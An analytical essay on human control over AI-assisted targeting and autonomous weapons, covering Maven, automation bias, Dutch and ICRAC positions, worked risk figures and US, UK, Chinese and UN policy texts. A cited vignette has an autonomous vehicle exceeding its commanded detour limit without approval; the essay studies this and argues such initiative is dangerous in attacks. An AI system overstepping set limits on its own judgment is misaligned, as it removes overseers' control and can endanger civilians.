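At the tactical level, AI can direct a crew's or commander's attention to something they would otherwise miss. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, describes a case from October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

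A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that the three men in the vehicle were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed two of them and blew off Barakat's right arm. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

The software may have worked as intended, since there was a vehicle there. But it could not establish who was inside or whether they were a threat. Someone had to judge that near a dangerous raid, with little time and perhaps no other information. Without Maven, the commander might never have faced the decision. Maven gave the commander more control in one sense, by revealing the vehicle, but it also put at risk three people whom nobody had noticed.

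The same kind of speed can protect people. The head of the US Air Force's special operations command said that AI had cut the time needed to pass threat intelligence to cockpits in the Iran campaign from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the Washington Institute. Armed forces can reasonably accept much less checking for a warning than for a target, because a false warning may only make a pilot change course, while a commander who acts on a false target may kill someone.

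### How a decision can weaken while the approval stays in place

If the staff in the fuel-depot example replaced much of its process with an AI system, the commander would still approve every attack and be legally responsible for it. But several changes could make that approval less meaningful.

The most obvious change is the number of targets people have to review. Five reviewers who each work eight hours have 12 minutes for each of 200 targets. If the system produces 1,000 targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, they have less than two and a half minutes for each. That may be enough to read the summary of the depot's file, but hardly enough to look for recent photographs of the buses.

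Time pressure can have a similar effect even when there are few targets, because a reviewer may feel unable to wait for better information about a lorry that will soon reach the town. The ICRC notes that armies have recognised the value of "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing down to avoid civilian casualties. Fast software makes waiting look riskier. If the enemy can also act within minutes, the target may escape or friendly troops may be killed while a commander waits.

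People may also rely on the system's output without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. The ICRC says that this bias can be worse when the output fits what the user already expects. The Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites is an example. Experience can reinforce the habit. A reviewer who has approved 200 sound recommendations in a row has good evidence that the system is usually right, and so has less reason to examine the next one, even if it is the depot with the buses.

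Combining several steps into one removes chances to catch a mistake. Holland Michel warns that a complex system can merge analyses that different people used to perform and leave the user able only to accept or reject the resulting plan. Suppose an analyst, a vetting officer, a weaponeer and a legal adviser each have a 30 percent chance of noticing the buses. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 percent for a single reviewer. The drop would be smaller if all four had relied on the same outdated file, as checks at Belgrade and Minab appear to have done.

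A reviewer also sees only what the system has selected. A commander who rejects the depot may get another depot in its place, because the software searches for fuel sites, not for a valve on the pipeline outside town. Wood and colleagues list framing effects among the main dangers of decision support. A commander may judge the depot differently if the file presents it as "enemy fuel storage, 94 percent confidence" than if the file begins with the town's buses and ambulances, even when the facts are the same.

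These problems can occur without AI. A commander who approves two hundred human-made files in one stack is also rubber-stamping them, and the crew in Uruzgan had hours to watch a convoy and still wrongly convinced themselves it was Taliban. AI can make such failures more frequent by removing one limit on them, the time analysts needed to produce a file.

### The case for better information and speed

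Defenders of these systems can point to the legal duty to verify targets, which requires commanders to consider the information available from all sources. When people can watch only a small part of the video that drones collect, they may miss evidence of civilians in the rest. The ICRC, which is generally cautious about AI, accepts that well-designed systems could help commanders meet this duty, but thinks relying on a single system's output would probably not be enough.

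Faster software can also give staff more time for judgement. If it cuts the search for nearby schools and hospitals from three hours to a minute, the staff can spend the time saved on doubtful cases. CSET studied how AI might help plan daily air missions, a cycle that takes 72 hours, and concluded that AI could make the work faster and more flexible while preserving its quality and human judgement. A shorter cycle would give a target's circumstances less time to change between approval and attack. But CSET describes a possible use rather than a measured result, and it found that much of the data such a tool would need is scattered across individual units in slides and spreadsheets.

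A system could look for reasons not to attack. It could compare every proposed target with current public maps, flag buildings whose use had changed, and hold the file until a person had dealt with the warning. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that merely copies existing military tasks can make those errors happen faster.

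This is a strong argument about what AI could do, but it depends on how armed forces use the time they save. A staff gains control if it uses that time to examine the same 200 targets more carefully, but probably loses some if it uses it to approve 2,000. The statements about Iran, like most of the reporting on Gaza, emphasise the number of targets and the speed of finding them.

### What evidence would decide between them

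American forces introduced Maven's software to Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's analysis found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm there, and the headline reported an increase. But comparing the years before and after the software arrived cannot show whether it made things better or worse. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have raised casualties by itself, and it is still secret which strikes used Maven.

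The earlier use of drones shows why better technology may not be enough to protect civilians. Drones can watch a target for hours and carry precise weapons, but Ekelhof cites research by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American defence research organisation, which found that civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training. Failing to address problems outside the aircraft increased the risk to civilians.

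A fairly simple controlled experiment could test whether AI strengthens human control. Experimenters could give officers realistic target files, some containing a planted error such as a school recorded as a barracks. They could randomly assign some officers an AI recommendation and others only the raw intelligence, and vary the time allowed. If AI strengthens control, officers who use it should catch more errors without rejecting more sound targets. If they catch fewer, and the gap widens when officers have less time, the critics would have good evidence that human approval is becoming a formality.

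Armed forces could also use their own logs to see how long each reviewer had a file open, what else they consulted, and how often they rejected a recommendation. A low rejection rate could mean that the recommendations were good or that nobody was checking them. Auditors could tell which was true by examining a random sample of approved targets in detail, including ones that forces never attacked.

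Investigators would then need to compare expected harm with actual harm, for strikes with and without AI on similar targets under similar rules. They would also need to report total harm as well as the average per strike. If AI halved civilian deaths per strike but allowed four times as many strikes, twice as many civilians would die.

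## Is human control before an attack enough?

A commander who launches Roorda's tank-hunting machine sets its limits but does not choose a particular tank, and cannot stop the machine afterwards. Roorda considers this enough control if the expected effects are lawful at launch. Critics reply that the commander has controlled only the conditions, and that a person should still judge each attack close to the time it happens.

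### Control in the wider loop

The best-known official defence of human control before an attack is *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), which the Dutch government's Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) wrote with a committee of international lawyers. The report distinguishes the narrow loop, in which the weapon itself selects and engages a target, from the wider loop, which is the whole targeting process.

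AIV defines an autonomous weapon as one that leaves people out of the narrow loop. It attacks whatever matches its programmed criteria, and nobody can stop the attack after launch. Israel's Harpy, one such weapon, was already in service. It flies a search pattern over a chosen area and attacks enemy radars. Its operators know what kind of target it will hit, but not which one.

Like Roorda, AIV argued that people still play a crucial role, because the real decision to use force is made earlier, at launch. This makes the commander's job harder, because the commander must know before launching how likely the sensors are to misread a signal, whether the programmed criteria allow false targets, and who else is in the area. AIV accepted that human control would no longer exist if a weapon could rewrite its rules from experience and nobody could predict what it would do.

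AIV relied partly on Roorda's chapter, and Ekelhof, then a doctoral student, attended the committee's meetings as an observer. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if the three had reached the same view independently.

The Dutch cabinet also placed humans in the wider loop, according to a parliamentary paper on the government website Officiële Bekendmakingen. The opposition party GroenLinks objected that the government should demand at least "on the loop" control, in which a person can intervene during the attack.

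Seven years later, AIV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022) moved some way towards the critics. AIV kept the wider loop and extended it back to the design and purchase of weapons, reasoning that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier people need to control it. But it also urged the government to seek a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, which select and engage targets without human involvement. The wording leaves it unclear whether the ban would cover a weapon like Harpy, which people send to a chosen area but cannot stop. AIV also asked whether a person must approve each target or need only be able to block an attack, but did not answer.

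Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* makes a more recent case for early control. It divides control among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders limit where, when and against what a weapon may operate. Operators guide and watch the weapon and can end an attack. Operators may have the least control because they get tired, trust the machine too much or cannot keep up with it. A commander's limits on a mission can therefore provide more control than an operator's last-minute intervention.

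This fits the Patriot shootdowns, in which the operators had about a minute to decide and the software's designers had years. But Just Security calls operators essential as the final safeguard. The argument supports adding earlier human control to the operator's control, and gives little reason to remove the operator.

### The demand for control over each attack

The campaign group Article 36 made the phrase "meaningful human control" central to the debate from 2013. In a 2016 paper for the group, Roff and Moyes asked whether such control should apply to the technology or to the wider situation in which people use it. Article 36 wants people to control individual attacks.

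The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Sharkey chairs, asked for more in a 2014 statement to states. It said a commander should have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", notice any change since the attack was planned, and be able to call it off quickly.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make the most detailed criticism of the Dutch view in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for ICRAC. They accept that planners can control an attack on a target whose location they already know. But they argue that the wider loop offers little help with dynamic targeting, where the target appears during the mission. If civilians are in the area, the state still has a duty to protect them but no longer has anyone who can act on it. Loitering weapons, which circle for hours in search of a target, make this worse because the conditions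 that justified the launch may no longer hold.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also think some of their own side's proposals are too strict, because one rule for every weapon could ban defences that few people object to, such as Iron Dome. They want the required control to depend on the mission, the place and the weapon's abilities, and they adapt a five-level scale from Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | When they would allow it |
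|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | For planned attacks on known targets, or where there are no civilians, as on the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, but a person can stop it | For purely defensive systems |
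| 5 | Software selects and attacks with nobody involved after launch | Only if the limits are so tight that every target is clearly a person's choice |

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, as a borderline case. An operator can fire several at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that they do not all hit the same one. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as full human control because a person chose those tanks. But an operator can also draw a "kill box" on a map and let the missile hit any suitable target inside it. They do not count this as full control, because the operator believes there are valid targets in the box but has not picked one.

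The Royal Air Force faced this problem in Afghanistan. An early version of the Brimstone missile worked only in autonomous mode, which did not fit the campaign's rules of engagement, so in 2007 the air force asked for a version that a person could guide to a chosen target with a laser. The example supports the critics, because officers decided that a kill box gave too little control for that war. It also supports the other side, because they made that decision in advance through rules of engagement, which are part of the wider loop.

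The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also rejected the Dutch idea. In a 2019 statement that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, it said that control in the wider loop does not "adequately capture the requirement for human control" under IHL.

### Cruise missiles and catapults

AIV replied to ICRAC that people have used weapons without a perfect live view of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons let anyone change a projectile's course or abort an attack. In support, it cited a 2015 working paper on meaningful human control from the American think tank CNAS. AIV's argument is a good one against ICRAC's 2014 standard, because most artillery shells would fail it, and so would the F-16 pilot who bombs a compound through cloud.

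The missile comparison is much weaker against Article 36. A cruise missile that nobody can recall still flies to a place that somebody chose. The officers who planned the Minab strike were terribly wrong about the building, but they chose to aim at it. The commander who launches the tank-hunting machine does not know what it will hit, where or when. The comparison shows that a person need not be able to stop every weapon in flight, but it leaves open whether a person must choose each target.

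AIV also gives the example of a pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft on a radar screen. The pilot may never see the other aircraft and relies on instruments to identify it. This shows that people can make an informed choice through machines, which the critics do not deny. But the pilot's choice is about one aircraft and is made seconds before the shot.

### What time, area and target type do to the risk

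How well early limits work depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose the tank-hunting machine searches a stretch of farmland, and civilian vehicles that resemble tanks, such as bulldozers and large harvesters, enter the area at an average of 0.5 an hour. The software mistakes 2 percent of them for tanks. The expected number of wrong attacks is the arrival rate multiplied by the length of the mission and the error rate:

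30-minute mission: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005

72-hour mission: 0.5 × 72 × 0.02 = 0.72

A commander who launched the short mission 200 times could expect one wrong attack. A single long mission has about a 51 percent chance of at least one wrong attack, if the vehicles arrive independently and the machine carries enough ammunition. The software is equally accurate on both missions, so the commander could not determine which mission is acceptable by testing the weapon alone.

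Shorter missions do not make the machine safer per hour. Covering 72 hours would take 144 half-hour missions, and the expected total would still be 0.72. The commander would have 144 opportunities to check the area again before launching and to stop if something has changed, but the shorter missions help only if someone makes those checks.

Limits on area and target type work in a similar way. If traffic is spread evenly, searching half the area halves the expected number to 0.36. If the machine searches the whole area but attacks only vehicles with both tracks and a long gun barrel, and this rules out nine in ten lookalikes, the expected number falls to 0.072. But the machine will then miss a tank whose crew has hidden the barrel under branches.

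Article 36 identified the same factors in 2015, according to AIV. The risk to civilians grows with the length of the mission, the size of the area, the breadth of the target description, and the number of people and objects that might match it. Article 36's example was a weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape and attacks a school bus.

AIV used the same factors to argue that human control before an attack can be real. The commander who cuts the mission from 72 hours to 30 minutes reduces the expected harm by more than 99 percent, even with no further control over the weapon. But a time limit is not enough where traffic is heavy. On a road with 20 similar vehicles an hour, the 30-minute mission gives 0.2 expected wrong attacks, 40 times the figure for the farmland.

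These calculations depend on numbers that a commander may not have. Someone has to count the traffic, and engineers have to measure the error rate with vehicles, weather and camouflage like those in the search area. If the true error rate is 10 percent, every figure above should be five times as high.

### When circumstances change after the launch

The calculation also assumes that the traffic stays the same. Suppose that on the second day a nearby town evacuates, and 20 farm and construction vehicles an hour carry families through the search area for six hours. The machine would then encounter 120 of these vehicles and could be expected to attack 2.4 by mistake. The commander's estimate at launch was 0.72 for the whole mission. That estimate may have been reasonable at the time, and the decision to launch may have been lawful.

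Critics argue that early control cannot be enough because the facts can change after it is exercised. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out that this can happen between programming the weapon and launching it, and again between the launch and the strike. The duty to cancel an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military is of little use if nobody is watching or nobody can reach the weapon.

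A warship or an incoming missile is military by its nature and will still be military in an hour, but a bridge or a house is a military objective only because of how people use it, and that use can end when the soldiers leave. Boulanin and colleagues think a commander may sometimes reasonably rely on the weapon's criteria for targets that are military by nature, such as warships. For targets such as bridges and houses, someone needs to keep checking that they are still military objectives. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

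People are the hardest targets because their legal status can change in a moment. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected, and sensors may not detect the change. The ICRC opposes any use of autonomous weapons against people. AIV disagrees, and would allow weapons under meaningful human control to attack combatants where the risk to civilians is minimal. Its argument addresses the danger to civilians but not to soldiers who surrender, whom it is unlawful to attack even where there are no civilians.

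Defenders of early control can fairly reply that people also act on old information. A bomber crew may receive no new information after take-off, and the law requires only feasible precautions. But on this argument, the choice of weapon is one of those precautions. If a commander could instead use a drone with a live video link, and has the time and people to watch the video, it is harder to argue that nothing more was feasible.

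### How large is one attack?

The law requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to judge whether it is lawful. With an ordinary bomb, it is usually clear what "the attack" means. If a machine searches for 72 hours and destroys nine vehicles in different places, this could count as one attack or nine.

If each strike is a separate attack, the commander has made no judgement about any particular one, but if the whole mission is one attack, the commander made a single judgement at launch that covered all nine strikes. The Dutch view depends on something like the second reading. Boulanin and colleagues also treat the launch as the start of the attack, because anything in the area that fits the target description is in danger from then on, whether or not the sensors have found it.

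That reading supports early control only up to a point. If there were no limit to the size of one attack, a commander could send a machine over a whole province for a month and call it a single decision. The expected advantage and harm would then be too vague to compare. The first Additional Protocol already forbids one version of this, bombarding a town as if several clearly separate military objectives in it were one target.

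Some of the experts whom SIPRI and the ICRC brought together in 2019 thought that better technology could eventually meet these legal demands, so commanders would need less control during an attack. Others thought that proportionality requires a human value judgement that sensor data cannot replace. Both groups agreed that users today must control the weapon's limits, its surroundings and how people interact with it. The second group has the better case on proportionality, because counting three civilians does not settle whether three deaths would be excessive. But a person could make that judgement before launch if the mission were small enough for them to anticipate what might happen.

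There is also a moral argument for a late decision. A person about to fire may choose not to, even if the attack would be lawful. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a machine fires when the data match its target description, so this discretion disappears unless someone is supervising with enough time to intervene. The Australian pilots who refused to drop their bombs in Iraq used this discretion. Their refusals depended on what each pilot saw, so no planner could have written them into the orders.

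AIV replied that the use of force is still intentional if a person decides to launch. It saw no serious ethical problem as long as people keep meaningful control. Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert who strongly opposed weapons beyond human control, was also interested in the idea that assessing a small, fixed area in advance could be a form of control. He did not think lawful results were enough, and would have opposed machines without such control even if they saved lives.

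### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given armed forces a practical reason to rely on human control before an attack. An operator usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video, and the enemy tries to jam the radio link. The link often fails near the target, when the operator needs it most.

By 2025 Ukrainian companies were fitting drones with software for the last part of the flight. The operator locks on to a vehicle on the screen, and the drone then follows and hits it, even if the signal disappears. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

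A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 30 seconds. Most of the critics could accept this, because a person has chosen the particular target and seen it half a minute before impact. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, it is close to full human control. However, the operator may be unable to stop the drone if a child walks up to the vehicle. The software might also lose the vehicle behind smoke and follow another one, which would bring back the problem of misidentification on a small scale.

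The case is different when a drone searches for its own target. In October 2023, New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian drone Saker Scout could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had attacked some targets without an operator, on a small scale. These claims came from its developer, which had an interest in making the drone sound advanced. If the account is right, the drone worked roughly like the tank-hunting machine, and its safety depended on how many civilian vehicles were near the front and how long it searched.

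Jamming therefore creates pressure to exercise control earlier, since a person cannot approve a strike over a dead radio link. But both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, so the operator can watch and steer until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. The wide use of these drones shows that whether a drone loses its link depends partly on its design, and that an army can sometimes keep a person in control if it accepts such drawbacks.

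### Control that many people share

AIV says that human control should never rest with a single person. When designers, planners, commanders and operators share control, several people can catch a mistake, but each may assume that someone else has done the checking. Sharing control also risks leaving nobody with the whole picture and dividing legal responsibility.

The rules for identifying targets in Iraq in 2003 left this kind of gap between ground troops and pilots. Another could arise with the tank-hunting machine if an engineer knows that it mistakes harvesters for tanks, a local intelligence officer knows that the harvest starts on Monday, and the commander who launches it on Monday knows neither.

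Boulanin and colleagues therefore say that dividing the work should strengthen, and must not dilute, people's ability to control the weapon. In practice, this means naming someone to bring the facts together before launch, with the authority to refuse it, and giving that person the engineer's test results in a form that fits the mission. "Two percent overall" is much less useful to the commander than "two percent on dry roads, and fifteen percent on harvesters in dust".

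Late control can also disappear if one person has too much to watch. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the roboticists Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

One drone with one payload needs three people, and twenty such drones would need 41. These figures come from only a rule of thumb, but they suggest that an army with a single supervisor for a large swarm cannot claim close control over each drone. If the army does not have 41 people, it can send fewer drones or tighten the limits on where they fly.

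Rubber-stamping is as much a problem here as it is with AI target lists. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a weapon whose operator merely accepts the computer's choices could be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. Control over each attack therefore requires a person with enough time and information to disagree with those choices.

### Three kinds of control

Boulanin and colleagues try to combine early and late control. They sort the available measures into three groups and argue that most situations will need all three:

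- **Controls on the weapon's parameters of use** limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the weapon's effects. They can also make the weapon switch itself off or return if it leaves its area.
- **Controls on the environment** keep civilians away from the weapon, for example with roadblocks, warnings or an exclusion zone at sea.
- **Controls through human–machine interaction** let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

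The table applies one measure from each group to the 72-hour mission. The size of each effect is invented.

| Measure | Expected wrong attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Search half the area | 0.36 |
| Set up roadblocks that keep out nine in ten civilian vehicles | 0.072 |
| Have a supervisor who stops three in four wrong attacks | 0.18 |
| All three | 0.009 |

The measures' effects multiply because each one deals with cases that the others let through. If jamming cuts off the supervisor, the expected number rises from 0.009 to 0.036, which is still far below 0.72. If thousands of evacuees push through the roadblocks, the supervisor matters much more. One event can also defeat several measures at once. For example, an enemy offensive might both jam the link and send the population fleeing.

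Boulanin and colleagues say that involvement at earlier stages "cannot be a substitute for control measures implemented at the point of use". This conflicts with the Dutch view less than it seems to, because their "users" include those who plan and decide on an attack, and many of their measures, such as a time limit or an exclusion zone, take effect through decisions that people make before the launch. Boulanin and colleagues mainly reject the idea that good design, testing and general policy could replace a judgement about using a particular weapon at a particular place and time. AIV also asks the commander to make that judgement.

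The two sides would therefore permit many of the same attacks. Both would keep the tank-hunting machine out of a busy town, AIV because the commander could not foresee the effects, and Amoroso and Tamburrini because nobody would check each target. Both sides accept automatic defences against incoming missiles.

They disagree more about who should decide. AIV's 2015 report leaves the judgement largely to the commander, within existing law. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree in advance on the situations in which less human control is acceptable. Commanders know the local facts, but because they have a mission to complete, they may be tempted to believe that an area is emptier than it is. An agreed rule leaves less room for such misjudgement, but the states that write it cannot foresee every case. The worked example gives some support to a mixed solution, in which states would agree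 on firm outer limits for duration and for the use of these weapons near civilians, and commanders could set stricter limits for each mission.

### Theories that join the levels

In 2021 the philosopher Steven Umbrello proposed combining two accounts of control that other scholars had treated separately. The first concerns military operations, where, as Ekelhof describes, planning and orders already restrict what a weapon may do. The second, from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, concerns design. They ask whether a system responds to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and whether its behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it (tracing).

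The tank-hunting machine fails the tracking test if it keeps attacking harvesters, because the commander's reason for launching it was to destroy tanks. It fails the tracing test if nobody involved understood that it could make this mistake. Umbrello concludes that even "full" autonomy need not be a problem when both the weapon's design and the military planning are sound. The argument does not fully support this conclusion, because a well-designed weapon in a well-run plan can still encounter an evacuation that neither the designer nor the planner expected, and the theory has no rule for when someone must be able to intervene.

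Ilse Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum paid more attention to what happens after a failure. Their framework, also from 2021, combines technical control of the weapon, the work of the people around it, and governance by institutions that can demand an explanation. They compared it with the controls the Dutch armed forces already used and found two main gaps. An oversight body cannot call back a drone, but it can make commanders explain why they expected no harvesters in August, which may change how they plan the next mission. Like the investigations Miller would require, this oversight helps only if its lessons reach the next commander.

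### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving up the word "control". It argues that controlling a machine closely defeats the purpose of making it autonomous, slows it down and depends on communications that an enemy can cut. It prefers to treat the machine somewhat like a junior officer under "mission command", the Western military practice in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

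Their example is the evacuation of a badly wounded soldier when enemy missiles make it too dangerous to send a helicopter. The commander orders an unmanned ground vehicle to carry the soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses a partly covered one, ranks concealment above speed, and tells the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey.

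A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message but has no signal, so it takes the detour without waiting for an answer. The commander approves the decision afterwards, and the soldier arrives safely. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the sort of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

The evacuation is a sensible use of delegation. Going beyond the limit served the commander's intent, because waiting could have killed the patient and a wrong turn would probably have caused only a delay or a damaged vehicle. But the vignette contains no attack. Suppose the tank-hunting machine reached the edge of its permitted area, found no tanks, lost its signal, and searched another 7 percent of the map because the commander's purpose was to destroy the enemy brigade. The extra strip might contain the road that the evacuees are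 using, and in an attack the limit may be the only protection for people the commander never meant to endanger.

Mission command also relies on a relationship that commanders do not have with machines. Commanders give subordinates freedom because they have trained together and trust each other, and because the subordinate can understand why an order exists. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines and replace it with the commander's confidence in a tested system. Repeated testing can justify that confidence when the system has to drive around a fallen tree, but it is much harder to justify when the system has to decide whether an unexpected group of people has changed the purpose of a mission.

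The researcher S. Kate Devitt, who used the term in 2023, had a more cautious version in mind. Hepworth and colleagues explain that Devitt borrowed from medicine, where patients can write treatment instructions in case they later cannot speak for themselves. A commander would likewise record in advance what a machine may do in a range of situations. For example, the commander could instruct the tank-hunting machine to stop searching if the signal fails and traffic rises above two vehicles an hour. The machine could follow that order without understanding the commander's purpose, but someone would have to anticipate the evacuation before the launch.

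## What do national policies and draft international rules require at each level?

Official texts on autonomous weapons mostly require human control at two points. Defence ministries check a weapon before they buy or field it, and commanders limit each mission before it starts. The texts require much less in the last seconds before an attack, and they barely cover the decisions of political leaders or the software that proposes targets.

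### The American directive

American policy is set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. *Human Responsibility Retained*, published in May 2026 by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, still treated the 2023 version as current. Under the directive, designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each target, and the Pentagon deliberately left the meaning of "appropriate" open. A system that shoots down drones during a heavy attack may need less human input in the moment than a loitering weapon over a city.

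The most specific duties fall on senior officials, often years before an attack. If a company offered the US Army the tank-hunting machine, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve it before formal development, and a nearly identical group would have to do so again before the Army fielded it. Engineers would test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers would review it.

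The machine would also have to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it could not, it would have to break off or ask an operator for instructions. It could not search an extra 7 percent of the map, even if doing so seemed to serve the commander's purpose.

Weapons exempt from the senior review include those that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. A battery like Patriot would probably be exempt, even though Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

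The directive is much more general at the operational and tactical levels, where it mostly refers commanders and operators to rules that already bind them. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The armed services must train them to do so.

The Lieber Institute adds that commanders and operators must in practice be able to override the weapon when necessary. The directive is less strict. It treats weapons that an operator can override as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so a weapon that nobody can recall after launch could in principle pass the review.

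The directive is also an internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress's consent, though it must tell Congress when it does. Because the directive covers weapon systems, senior officials would have to review the tank-hunting machine but not Maven, even if Maven proposes a thousand targets a day.

### British and Chinese policy

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand, so the policy does not assign control to any one level.

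British diplomats defended this approach in the last week of the UN expert talks, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). They argued that focusing only on one moment in a weapon's life would miss the wider system by which states govern their forces. This argument is close to the Dutch idea of the wider loop and has the same weakness, because a policy that counts human control at every stage can fail to set a minimum at any of them.

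China has called since 2018 for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Its 2018 paper to the UN experts defines such a weapon as one that is lethal, works without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of circumstances, and can teach itself to exceed human expectations. The tank-hunting machine does not meet this definition because a commander limits its area and its engineers fix its target database. China's ban would therefore apply at the design stage to a weapon that few commanders would want, and would leave almost all real weapons to national discretion.

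Russia accepts that human control is important for obeying IHL. But in September 2026 its delegation said states should choose the "specific forms and methods of such control" themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

### The UN text, clause by clause

The expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent three years drafting common "elements" for a future instrument. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is the fullest version. It does not mention levels of command, but it is clear who would be responsible for most of its clauses.

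| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Who would mainly carry it out | For the tank-hunting machine |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire no weapon that cannot obey IHL | Government, before any war | Do not buy it if it cannot tell tanks from buses |
| Do not use a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Operational and tactical commanders | Do not launch it in dust if nobody has tested it in dust |
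| Keep a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations | Strategic commanders set up the chain, and lower commanders make the assessment | Name the officer who judges whether a launch is lawful |
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Operational commanders and tactical planners | Tanks only, in one valley, for 30 minutes, with at most three attacks |
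| Let no weapon change its mission parameters significantly without a person | Designers and tactical commanders | It may not start attacking lorries when it finds no tanks |
| Make timely deactivation possible, or build in self-destruction or a self-shutdown | Designers and operators | It switches off after 30 minutes |
| Review, test, train, and guard against automation bias | Defence ministry and armed services | Measure how often it mistakes harvesters for tanks |
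| Investigate incidents | Commanders and the state, after an attack | Find out why it hit a harvester |

The draft forbids unlawful uses outright, but says only that states "should" ensure the chain of command, the limits and deactivation. The deactivation clause joins its options with "and/or", so an army could comply by fitting just a timer, even if nobody could recall the machine when the evacuees arrived.

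The limit on the number of engagements deserves more attention than its brief wording suggests. In the evacuation example, limits on time and area gave little protection once the commander's estimate was out of date, and the machine would attack 2.4 civilian vehicles on average. If it had to stop after one attack and wait for a person, it could hit at most one, however wrong the estimate was.

According to the United Nations transcript, several states and the ICRC asked the group during the September session to restore the limit on the number of engagements. The ICRC rejected the argument that this limit merely duplicates the one on "scale". The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) lists scale, type of target, duration and area in its summary of the adopted elements, but not the number of engagements.

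The ICRC also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The December draft uses the broader term "military objects". Under the ICRC's wording, an autonomous weapon could target tanks but not fuel depots.

### What changed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of the session. In the draft that states considered that week, paragraph 35 covered the applicable law and paragraph 36 covered control and judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, urged states to keep paragraph 36 and its four main parts: a responsible chain of command, operational limits, human approval for changes to targets and mission parameters, and a way to deactivate the weapon.

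According to 日本時事新聞, the adopted elements call for responsible human command and control, suitable limits on operations, deactivation where feasible, and measures against automation bias. Türkiye stated for the record that it understands paragraph 36D as still letting a weapon act by itself within parameters that a person has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself.

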